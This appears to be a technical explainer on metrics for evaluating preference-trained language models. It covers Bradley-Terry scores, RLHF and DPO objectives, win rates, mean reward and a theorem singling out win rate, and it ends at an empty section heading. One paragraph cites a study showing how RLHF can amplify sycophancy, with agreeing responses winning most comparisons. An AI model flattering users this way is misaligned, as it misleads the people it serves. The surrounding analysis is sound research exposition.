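# Choosing evaluation metrics for preference learning models

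## What can be measured about a model trained on preferences?

Preference learning trains an AI model on comparisons in which a judge reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. Developers of language models use it for qualities that have no answer key, such as tone or clarity, where people can often tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't write a good one themselves. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one part of post-training, the work that turns a network trained to continue text into a useful assistant. Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. Developers then add preference training and a newer kind of reinforcement learning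 that rewards answers a program can check, such as the result of a calculation.

When a program can check a model's answers, evaluation can be as simple as counting the correct ones. Preference training has no such count, so researchers report a mixture of losses, accuracies, rewards, win rates and ratings. Some of these metrics score the language model and others score a helper model used during training, and they require quite different data.

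### How preference data arise

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, describe a preference dataset using four probability distributions. A prompt x comes from a distribution of prompts. Two responses, y₀ and y₁, each come from some source, usually a language model, and in many open datasets both come from the same model. A judge then labels the pair 1 if y₁ is better and 0 if y₀ is. The experimenter chooses the prompts, the sources of responses, and the setting in which judges label them, but not the labels themselves. The judges determine the preference probability, which is how often judges in that setting prefer y₁ to y₀ for the prompt x.

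In practice, the experimenter can have less control than this. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The operators choose which two models answer, but they influence the mix of prompts only through who comes to the site. By January 2024, about 90,000 visitors had cast about 240,000 votes, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

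Preference data also depends on how raters are asked. Lambert compares several interfaces in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook. Anthropic's early raters compared each pair on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favor one response, while Chatbot Arena lets voters declare a tie. Most developers then record only which response was chosen and which was rejected. A language model can judge the pairs instead of a person, and some pairs need no judge. For example, a program can sample one response to a prompt that includes "respond in all lowercase" and another to the same prompt without the instruction, then label the compliant response as preferred.

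A label is one draw, not the preference probability itself. If 70% of raters would prefer y₁, a single rater picks y₁ with probability 0.7, and the dataset records only that choice. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that the vast majority of datasets either use one rater per pair or publish only the aggregate verdict, so the proportion of raters who preferred each response is usually missing.

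### The Bradley–Terry model

Most methods get from scattered comparisons to scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Only differences count, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

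The assumption is strong because, for any three items, two of the preference probabilities determine the third. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33. Under the formula, the odds equal the exponential of the score gap. Score gaps add, so odds multiply, and A's odds against C must be 1.5 × 2.33 = 3.5, a probability of 3.5/4.5 ≈ 0.778. Real judges might prefer A to C with probability 0.65, or might prefer C, and then no set of scores reproduces all three probabilities. In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation".

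A single Bradley–Terry model can fail when people disagree. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a separate Bradley–Terry model with that user's own scores. The pooled preference probability is then an average of logistic curves, which is generally not a logistic function of any one score difference. A single model fitted to the pooled votes describes what they call a "mythical" user.

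### From labels to a trained model

The language model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution π over responses. Training starts from a reference model, π₀, which is usually an instruction-tuned model.

The simplest use of the data is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. This discards the rejected responses and trains the policy to make the preferred ones more likely, just as instruction tuning does with good answers.

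RLHF keeps both responses. In the version that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, developers first train a reward model, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. Its loss on a labelled pair is

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The reward model's loss is 0.69 for a pair of responses with equal scores, 0.13 if the preferred response leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two points. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to maximise its average reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over responses y that the policy produces. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy moves towards responses that were improbable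 under the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With β = 0.5, if one response scores one point higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities is e² ≈ 7.4 times what it was under π₀.

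Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns that solution around. Solved for the reward, it reads r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains can go straight into the reward-model loss:

−log σ(β log[π(preferred | x) / π₀(preferred | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x)]).

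DPO minimises this loss on the labelled pairs, with no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. The policy's implicit reward is β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference model, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest scorer. It changes no weights, but the procedure as a whole behaves like a new policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) bounds how far this policy can move from the reference model. If the same reward function decides the comparison, the chosen response beats one further draw from the reference model with probability at most N/(N+1), because each of the N+1 draws is equally likely to be the best. The KL divergence from the reference model is at most log N − (N−1)/N. For N = 4, the limits are 0.8 and about 0.64. Earlier papers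 had treated the KL expression as an exact value, but with only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the expression grows without limit as N rises.

### A reward model is not a policy

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, while a policy writes the responses that matter to its users. The obvious way to test a reward model is on a fixed set of labelled pairs, but a good result there does not guarantee that a policy trained on the reward model's scores will write good responses.

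A reward model that is accurate on test pairs does not guarantee a good policy, partly because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards high scores wherever they occur, including on responses unlike any in the test. Training also uses more than the order of two responses. Doubling every score leaves every pair in the same order, but in the RLHF objective it has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. A policy's quality is not a reliable measure of the reward model either, since it also depends on the reference model, the penalty and how well the optimisation went. Lambert calls the gap between reward-model accuracy and policy quality "objective mismatch", and describes that accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy". Reward models are also not always used to train a policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists filtering training data and selecting responses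 at the time of use alongside RLHF.

A network trained with DPO is both a policy and, through its implicit reward, a reward model, so two different accuracies apply to it. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.4, and DPO shifts these to 0.2 and 0.3. The implicit reward now orders the pair correctly, because the preferred response's probability doubled while the rejected one's fell. The policy still produces the rejected response more often. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish the accuracy of the implicit reward (here called pairwise accuracy) from the accuracy of the policy's own likelihoods (ranking accuracy).

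### The candidate metrics

| Metric | Definition | Object it scores | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Training loss averaged over examples held out of training | A reward model, or a policy trained by DPO or supervised fine-tuning | Held-out labelled pairs; for DPO, also the reference model's likelihoods |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of labelled pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward | A reward model, including the implicit one in DPO | Labelled pairs |
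| Ranking accuracy | Share of labelled pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher likelihood | A policy | Labelled pairs and the policy's likelihoods |
| Mean reward | Average score of the policy's own responses under a reward model | A policy | Prompts, new responses and a reward model |
| Win rate | Average preference probability of the policy's responses over an opponent's | A policy, relative to that opponent | Prompts, new responses from both and a judge |
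| Leaderboard rating | Bradley–Terry score fitted to votes between many models | A policy, relative to the other models listed | Votes on many pairs of models |
| Average utility | Mean benefit of the policy's responses to a population of users | A policy, relative to that population | How much each user values each response |

Several of these definitions have variants. The chance level of pairwise accuracy depends on the test. *RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, uses pairs, so guessing scores 50%. In most questions of its successor, by Malik and colleagues, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. Ranking accuracy is affected by length, because a text's likelihood is a product of one factor per word or word fragment and shrinks as the text gets longer. Preferred responses tend to be longer. Chen and colleagues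 therefore also report a version that adjusts for length, though they add that nobody yet knows how to sample from the adjusted likelihoods.

Mean reward has no natural zero because the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between scores. Developers often shift the scores to average zero over a dataset. A mean reward of 2.3 is therefore informative only when compared with another policy's mean, computed with the same reward model on the same prompts.

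Win rate is averaged over prompts, the policy's responses and the responses of an opponent, or anchor. Zhang and Ranganath argue that it is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone. In the earlier example, A is preferred to C with probability 0.778 and B is preferred to C with probability 0.7. If, on a single prompt, the anchor always answers C and the policy answers A three quarters of the time and B otherwise, the policy's win rate is 0.75 × 0.778 + 0.25 × 0.7 ≈ 0.758. Evaluators seldom know the preference probabilities, so they estimate the win rate by having a judge compare sampled responses and counting the wins. They often plot win rate or mean reward against KL divergence to show how much a method gains relative to how far it moves the policy from the reference model.

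Models on a leaderboard are not all compared with one reference model, so their opponents can differ in strength. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, accounts for this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with one score per language model rather than one per response. Averaging each model's win rates would be simpler but, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, would ignore how strong its opponents were. Arena does not show all pairs equally often. Under its published policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), new and leading models may appear more often than others, and a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it is listed. To offset the uneven sampling, Chiang and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the ratings, reports each rating with a confidence interval.

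Average utility is the only metric in the table that depends on how strongly people care. Gölz and colleagues give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, then average over the users and over the policy's responses. A Bradley–Terry model generates each user's votes from that user's utilities, and its sharpness parameter, s, sets how reliably a given difference in utility decides the vote. Many independent votes by the same user on the same pairs would reveal that user's utilities up to a constant. Preference datasets rarely contain such repeated votes, and one vote from each of many anonymous users cannot replace them.

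## Which consistency conditions single out win rate?

Zhang and Ranganath base their case for win rate on a theorem they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. They set two conditions for evaluating a policy from preference data alone and prove that only the h-win rates meet both. An h-win rate is an average of h(P), where P is a preference probability and h is any strictly increasing function. Plain win rate is the case h(P) = P. The proof is short, and the conditions are more open to dispute.

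### The two conditions

Write V(p, π, q) for the metric, where p is the distribution of prompts, π is the policy and q is the anchor's distribution over responses. In the simplest case there is one prompt x, the policy always answers y and the anchor always answers z. Preference-consistency is about this case. It requires the metric to rise strictly with the preference probability, so that

V(x, y, z) = h(P(y ≻ z | x)) for some strictly increasing h.

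Average response length fails this test. Raters' opinions don't enter into it, so a long answer that everyone dislikes scores well.

Prevalence-consistency fixes how the simple cases combine once prompts and answers vary. It requires a weighted average over each of the three things that can vary:

- over prompts, V(p, π, q) = Σₓ p(x) · V(x, π, q);
- over the policy's responses, V(x, π, q) = Σ_y π(y | x) · V(x, y, q);
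- over the anchor's responses, V(x, y, q) = Σ_z q(z | x) · V(x, y, z).

In other words, the metric is linear in each distribution: the score of a mixture is the same mixture of the scores.

Suppose 99% of a service's traffic is coding questions and 1% is requests for poems, and a model beats the anchor 40% of the time on code and 90% of the time on poems. Averaging the two categories equally gives 65%, although the model loses most of the comparisons its users would see. Weighting them by their share of traffic gives 40.5%. Without the condition on the policy's responses, an evaluator could score a model by its best answer, even one it gives once in a thousand tries. Without the condition on the anchor's responses, a model could get most of its score by beating a bad response the anchor almost never gives.

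### From single responses to mixtures

The proof starts from the simplest case and lets one thing vary at a time. With everything fixed, the metric is h(P(y ≻ z | x)). Let the anchor vary, and the score becomes an average of these values weighted by q. Let the policy vary too, and it becomes an average of those averages weighted by π. Finally, average over prompts:

V(p, π, q) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y π(y | x) Σ_z q(z | x) · h(P(y ≻ z | x)).

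This is the h-win rate, and the conditions leave no freedom except the choice of h.

In the Bradley–Terry example, the preference probabilities were 0.6 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.778 for A over C. Suppose the anchor now answers B or C equally often. With h(P) = P, always answering A scores (0.6 + 0.778)/2 ≈ 0.689, and always answering B scores (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6, counting B against itself as 0.5. A policy that answers A three quarters of the time and B otherwise scores 0.75 × 0.689 + 0.25 × 0.6 ≈ 0.667. If this prompt makes up 80% of traffic and the policy scores 0.5 on the only other prompt, its overall win rate is about 0.633.

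Zhang and Ranganath give the proof for discrete distributions. This restriction matters little for language models, since there are only finitely many texts up to a given length.

The argument also needs h to be the same for every prompt and pair of responses. If h could differ between prompts, an evaluator could count each win on a medical question three times, and the metric would still rise with every preference probability and be linear in all three distributions. So preference-consistency has to mean that a prompt and two responses affect the score only through their preference probability. An evaluator who wants medical questions to count for more must change the distribution of prompts instead.

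### Accuracy on fixed pairs, and mean reward

Pairwise accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the condition on the policy's responses. The test pairs contain responses sampled earlier, often from another model, and accuracy weights them equally no matter how often the policy would produce them.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, so that a policy's likelihoods and its implicit reward order them the same way. One policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, so its accuracy on the pair is 1. Another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so its accuracy is 0. A service that sends half its requests to each policy produces the preferred response 35% of the time. The accuracy of this mixture is 0, whereas a linear metric would average the two policies' scores to 0.5. Accuracy can also be perfect when the policy rarely produces either response.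 A policy that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02, the rejected one 0.01 and a third response 0.97 orders the pair correctly, but its win rate depends almost entirely on the third response.

This rules out accuracy as a score for a policy. The theorem does not apply to a separate reward model, because it generates no responses, so accuracy could still be a good score for one.

Mean reward does qualify in one situation. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference probability, log[P/(1 − P)], equal the difference between the two responses' scores. If h is the log-odds function, the h-win rate is therefore

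(mean reward of the policy) − (mean reward of the anchor).

Mean reward and the log-odds win rate rank policies in the same order because the anchor's mean reward is the same for every policy compared. This requires that the preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model and that the reward model has recovered the Bradley–Terry scores, up to a constant for each prompt.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows when the first requirement holds. A Bradley–Terry model fits if and only if, for each prompt, there is a positive function g such that the ratio of how often y beats z to how often z beats y equals g(y)/g(z) for every pair of responses y and z. A developer can guarantee this by drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently, for example from one generator of good answers and another of bad ones, but ordinary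 human votes don't necessarily meet this condition.

When preferences don't fit a Bradley–Terry model, Pukdee and colleagues prove that training finds the closest one, measured by KL divergence averaged over the pairs in the dataset, so the choice of pairs can change the scores. Suppose raters prefer R to S, S to T and T to R, each with probability 0.6. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are equal. If it never compares R with T, the fit puts R about 0.81 points above T and predicts that raters prefer R to T with probability 0.69, when the true probability is 0.4. A mean reward computed from these scores is no longer an h-win rate for the raters' actual preferences.

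### The choice of h can reverse a ranking

Zhang and Ranganath's theorem singles out a family of metrics that can rank the same models differently. Their summary for general readers makes a stronger claim than the theorem supports, calling win rate "the only evaluation metric that respects the properties of the preference data".

In one example, two models and an anchor each give one answer per prompt. Model A's answer is preferred to the anchor's with probability 0.60 on every prompt. Model B's answer is preferred to the anchor's with probability 0.99 on half the prompts and 0.19 on the rest.

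| Function applied to each preference probability | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain win rate) | 0.60 | 0.59 | A |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 1.57 | B |
| Natural logarithm | −0.51 | −0.84 | A |
| 1 above one half, 0 below | 1.00 | 0.50 | A |

The log-odds function puts a lot of weight on near-unanimous verdicts. Moving a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. Plain win rate counts the two changes equally. Since mean reward is a log-odds win rate under the Bradley–Terry model, a developer who switches between mean reward and win rate changes how much weight near-unanimous verdicts get, perhaps without noticing.

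*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a sharper version of the conflict. It proves that responses that agree with the user can win almost every comparison against responses that don't and still have the lower mean reward, even when the preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model perfectly. For example, suppose every disagreeing response has a reward of 0, while an agreeing response has a reward of 3 nine times in ten and −30 otherwise. The agreeing responses win about 86% of comparisons, but their mean reward is −0.3.

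The last row of the table uses a step function, which is not strictly increasing, so it falls just outside the theorem. Researchers still use it; for example, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines win rate as the chance that the policy's response has a higher true reward than the comparator's, counting a tie as half. If a Bradley–Terry model with those rewards generates the votes, a response preferred by a narrow majority counts as a full win. So "win rate" in two papers can refer to different members of the family, or to something slightly outside it.

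Every h gives the same ranking of two models only if, at every threshold t, one model's share of comparisons with a preference probability above t is at least as large as the other's. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. It doesn't hold for models A and B, because A has more comparisons above 0.5 and B has more above 0.7.

Apart from the theorem, a practical reason to prefer the plain win rate is that counting wins estimates it even with one vote per comparison. A vote scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss has the preference probability, P, as its expected value. Scoring wins and losses with any other two numbers still gives an expected value that is linear in P, so no scoring of single votes can estimate the average log-odds. Estimating that average requires repeated votes on the same pair, or a model that relates different pairs, such as Bradley–Terry. *Efficient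 Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that the plain pairwise win rate does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption, provided that the data determine the preference probabilities for the relevant responses.

### How much linearity assumes

Zhang and Ranganath motivate prevalence-consistency as respect for how often prompts and responses occur, but a metric can respect these frequencies without being a weighted average. The theorem is most open to objection on this point. Its proof relies mostly on linearity, which by definition excludes several sensible kinds of metric.

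Tail-risk measures, such as the average over the worst 1% of prompts, are one example of metrics that depend on how often prompts occur but aren't linear in the prompt distribution. Suppose model C has a preference probability of 0.60 on every prompt, while model D has 0.62 on 98% of prompts and 0.05 on the remaining 2%. D has the higher plain win rate, 0.609 to 0.600. But on the worst 1% of prompts, C averages 0.60 and D averages 0.05, so a developer of medical software might reasonably choose C.

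A curved h can capture some of this concern. With the natural logarithm, C scores −0.511 and D scores −0.528, so C leads. But if the bad prompts make up 1% of traffic instead of 2%, D leads again, −0.503 to −0.511, even though its average over the worst 1% of prompts is still 0.05. The function h acts on each preference probability separately, so its value can't depend on whether a prompt falls in the worst 1%.

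Worst-case measures go further and score a model by its lowest preference probability on any prompt. D would score 0.05 whether the bad prompts made up 2% of traffic or one request in a million. The theorem's motivation seems stronger here, since a metric that ignores frequency is a poor summary of what most users get. Linearity is most natural when many people each make one request, every request matters equally, and nobody cares how the failures cluster.

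Linearity also means that h-win rate doesn't reward diversity. On a single prompt, a policy's h-win rate against a fixed anchor is the average of its answers' scores, so it can't exceed the score of the best answer. A model asked for a joke therefore scores no lower if it tells its best joke every time, even though a user who asked twice would notice the repetition. An evaluator can account for some diversity by changing the unit of comparison, for instance by asking for ten jokes in one response.

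Variety can also be valuable in a model that supplies candidates for best-of-N sampling. Suppose a base model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise, and a perfect selector keeps the better of two samples. The procedure returns the good answer three quarters of the time, so its win rate is three quarters of the way from the bad answer's score to the good answer's. If that win rate were linear in the base model, it would be halfway. The conditions hold if the evaluator treats the whole procedure as the policy, but fail if the evaluator uses that win rate to grade the base model.

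Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study an objective that scores a policy against whichever opponent is hardest for it, so mixing responses can raise the score. In the earlier example, raters prefer each of R, S and T to the next in a circle with probability 0.6. A policy that always gives the same response scores 0.4 against its hardest opponent, while a policy that gives each response a third of the time scores 0.5 against every opponent. Taking the minimum over opponents makes this score nonlinear, so it is not an h-win rate.

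Shi and colleagues also study which functions h give this game two desirable properties. The first is that if one response beats every other by majority, it should be the unique solution. Many functions ensure this, since they only need h(t) ≥ h(½) for probabilities t above one half and h(t) < h(½) for those below. The second is that if no such response exists, the solution should mix several responses. For functions continuous at one half, guaranteeing both properties also requires h(t) + h(1 − t) ≥ 2h(½) for every t. Plain probability and log-odds meet both conditions, but the logarithm violates this last inequality. Voting theory can thus give reasons to choose between functions that the theorem treats alike, though Shi and colleagues derive them for an objective that the theorem excludes.

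Finally, linearity excludes some metrics that rank policies exactly as win rate does. One example is log[W/(1 − W)], where W is a policy's overall win rate. On a leaderboard with only two models, this is the gap between their Bradley–Terry ratings. It preserves the order given by W because the rescaling comes after the averaging. Models A and B score 0.41 and 0.36 on this metric, so A still leads. But the metric is not linear in the policy, so it fails prevalence-consistency. An evaluator who only wants to know which model is better has no reason to impose a condition that accepts W and rejects its rescaled version.

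### The independence axiom

One way to avoid this last problem is to put the conditions on the ranking of policies instead of the score. Economists have done something similar since the 1940s, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed expected utility theory. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate their result for reinforcement learning. It concerns someone who ranks lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and it has four axioms. Completeness requires a verdict, possibly a tie, on any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that, for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1,

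A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

Under independence, someone who likes an apple at least as much as a banana must also like a coin flip between an apple and chocolate at least as much as a coin flip between a banana and chocolate. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes independence as a kind of cancellation law, because the shared component drops out of the comparison. Continuity requires that, if A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

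A ranking satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents it and is linear in mixtures. The function is unique up to multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

For a fixed prompt and anchor, a policy is a lottery over responses, so the condition on the policy's responses closely parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's result. They derive linearity from a ranking, while Zhang and Ranganath impose it on the metric directly. Starting from the ranking would allow harmless rescalings, since any strictly increasing function of a linear score gives the same ranking. It would also make the assumption easier to judge. Independence would mean that if model A is better than model B, then sending 30% of a service's traffic to A and the rest to model C is better than sending 30% to B and the rest to C. Preference-consistency would still have to link the utilities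 to raters' votes, and prompts and anchor responses would need similar assumptions of their own.

Independence has well-known counterexamples, and some resemble ordinary practice in AI development. Suppose a developer wants the highest win rate among models that give harmful answers at most 1% of the time. Model E has a win rate of 0.55 and a harm rate of 0.8%, and model F has 0.70 and 1.6%. The developer chooses E because F exceeds the limit. Now suppose each is mixed half and half with a model that has a win rate of 0.50 and never gives a harmful answer. The mixture with E has a win rate of 0.525 and a harm rate of 0.4%, and the mixture with F has 0.60 and 0.8%. Both meet the limit, so the developer now prefers the mixture with F. Bowling and colleagues construct the same kind of reversal for a reinforcement learning agent that maximises one reward subject to a limit on another. They conclude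 that such constrained objectives don't always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that the axiom is too strict, since wanting a limit on harm is hardly irrational.

A developer who ranks models by harm rate and uses win rate only to break ties satisfies independence but violates continuity. If E has the lowest harm rate of three models and F the next lowest, a mixture of E and the third model ranks equal to F only if it happens to have both the same harm rate and the same win rate as F.

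Common attitudes to risk can also violate independence. In a 1953 example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so the two preferences together violate independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites this paradox as the reason the axiom excludes risk-sensitive objectives. The tail-risk measure that favoured model C is such an objective, so anyone who finds it reasonable has grounds to reject linearity in the theorem as well.

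### Preference data alone

There seems to be no published reply to the theorem, but other researchers have reached related conclusions with different arguments. Sriraman and Block also favour win rate over expected reward, without using consistency conditions. They argue that developers mostly see rewards through comparisons, so it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the order of the responses. That seems too strong if the preference probabilities are known. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 imply the same order but very different levels of agreement, and under the Bradley–Terry model they determine the gap in scores.

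Sriraman and Block's results illustrate how much can depend on the metric. An earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues judged best-of-N sampling by expected true reward and found it suboptimal. Sriraman and Block judge it by win rate and prove that it is optimal when N is well chosen, and that the more complicated method Huang and colleagues proposed can do arbitrarily worse. But the analyses also differ in what they assume about the reward model. Huang and colleagues assume that it has a small squared error, while Sriraman and Block assume only that it rarely misorders two typical responses.

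Zhang and Ranganath's conclusion also assumes that only preference data is available. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows how restrictive that can be. It treats a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies, and post-training as learning which strategy to use for each query. A labeller compares the strategies' answers without error, as often as the developer likes. Even so, for any training method there are utilities for which the best achievable model is better than the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The paper proves a similar impossibility for noisy votes that follow a Bradley–Terry model.

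In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model must choose one of three strategies and use it for all three queries. The first strategy gives the best answer to two queries and the worst to the third, while the second strategy ranks second on all three. The first wins two of the three comparisons, but the second can have higher total utility if it is only slightly worse on those two queries and much better on the third. The comparisons would be the same if the second were much worse on the two queries and only slightly better on the third, so switching to another metric computed from them would not help. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers need people to give numerical scores as well as comparisons.

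## Does a better training loss bring a higher win rate?

Measuring win rate during training requires generating and judging new responses at every checkpoint (saved copy of the model). Training already computes the loss, so many developers instead keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. This makes sense only if a lower loss goes with a higher win rate. For DPO it often doesn't, and the loss can stop tracking win rate before the first pass through the data is complete. RLHF looks better in theory, but actual training can fall well short of the theory.

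### Correspondence and consistency

Zhang and Ranganath define two properties that can link an h-win rate, V, to a training objective, O, which training tries to maximise. (A loss is an objective with its sign reversed.)

- Win rate-correspondence: if O(π) > O(π′), then V(π) > V(π′).
- Win rate-consistency: a policy that maximises O also has the highest attainable V.

If an objective has correspondence, whenever one policy scores better than another on it, that policy also has the higher win rate, so a developer can trust the objective throughout training. Consistency guarantees only that the objective's best solution also has the best win rate, so the objective can still improve for long stretches while the win rate falls.

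An objective that is itself an h-win rate trivially has both properties. But developers nearly always add a KL penalty, which makes the objective O(π) = V(π) − β · KL, and neither property holds as stated. O can rise even when the win rate V falls slightly, if the policy moves much closer to the reference model. Weaker, "regularised" versions of both properties still hold. If O rises, either V has risen or the KL divergence has fallen, since O depends on nothing else. And the policy that maximises O has the highest V among all policies at least as close to the reference model, because a policy with a higher V and no greater KL divergence would also have a higher O.

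The rest of the discussion uses a small example with one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C. Raters prefer A to B with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.6, so the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 0.93 that they prefer A to C. The reference model, which is also the anchor, produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A model that always answers A has a win rate of 0.872 against the reference model, compared with 0.5 for always answering B and 0.407 for always answering C.

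With β = 1, the best policy under the RLHF objective is (0.54, 0.30, 0.16), with a win rate of 0.69. As β shrinks towards zero, the best policy approaches always answering A, and its win rate approaches 0.872, the highest any policy can reach here. If the objective uses plain win rate instead of mean reward, the best policy at β = 1 is (0.14, 0.50, 0.36), with a win rate of only 0.52. Probabilities vary much less than log-odds, so the same β is a far heavier penalty. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, without any penalty and under the Bradley–Terry model, the same policies maximise every h-win rate against every anchor.

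| Training method | Win rate-correspondence | Win rate-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising an h-win rate with no penalty | Yes | Yes |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | Regularised version | Regularised version |
| DPO | No, not even the regularised version | Regularised version |
| Supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses | No | No |

The RLHF row needs some caution because RLHF maximises a log-odds win rate, which can rise while the plain win rate falls. The guarantee also applies only to the win rate that the reward model predicts, and raters may disagree with those predictions. Zhang and Ranganath give the same two ticks to Nash learning from human feedback, but the opponent there is also a model in training, so a gain is only against the current opponent.

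### A lower DPO loss with a lower win rate

DPO has the same ideal solution as RLHF but optimizes toward it differently, and before training reaches that solution, the loss can improve while the win rate falls. One cause is the fixed dataset. Suppose the labelled pairs compare only A with B, and training moves the policy to probabilities of 0.05 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.90 for C. The ratio of A's probability to B's is now much higher than in the reference model, so the average loss at β = 1 drops from 0.69 to 0.34. But the policy now usually answers C, and its win rate has dropped from 0.50 to 0.43.

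New samples don't cure this. In a counterexample from Zhang and Ranganath, every pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, and the loss uses the raters' exact preference probabilities. If P is the true probability that one response beats the other and P̂ is the probability that the implicit rewards predict, the loss on a pair is

−P log P̂ − (1 − P) log(1 − P̂).

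With β = 1, the implicit reward is log(π/π₀), so P̂ depends only on how much the policy has multiplied each response's probability. The first policy, (0.60, 0.07, 0.33), has multiplied A by 6, B by 0.14 and C by 0.825, so its P̂ for A over B is 6/(6 + 0.14) ≈ 0.98. The second policy, (0.56, 0.43, 0.01), has multiplied them by 5.6, 0.86 and 0.025.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability that A beats B (true value 0.90) | 0.98 | 0.87 |
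| Predicted probability that A beats C (true value 0.93) | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Predicted probability that B beats C (true value 0.60) | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| DPO loss (lower is better) | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Log-odds win rate | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| RLHF objective at β = 1 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The first policy has a better DPO loss than the second, but it wins less often and has moved further from the reference model. A better DPO loss therefore doesn't guarantee a higher win rate, even when the win rate is penalised for distance from the reference model. The RLHF objective correctly ranks the second policy higher.

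Most of the mismatch between loss and win rate comes from B and C. The first policy's implicit reward ranks C above B. The second policy's implicit reward orders all three pairs correctly, but it greatly overestimates the probability that B beats C, and this gives a higher loss on that pair (1.44) than the first policy's wrong ordering does (1.22). The overestimate is harmless to someone reading the answers, because moving probability from C to B improves the output no matter how much is moved.

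These differences are small and come from a constructed case, and failing correspondence is not by itself a serious flaw. A classifier can lower its cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, and still make more mistakes, yet people train good classifiers with it. A counterexample can't show how often real DPO training lowers the win rate as the loss improves, which is what matters.

### The limit on fine-tuning with preferred responses

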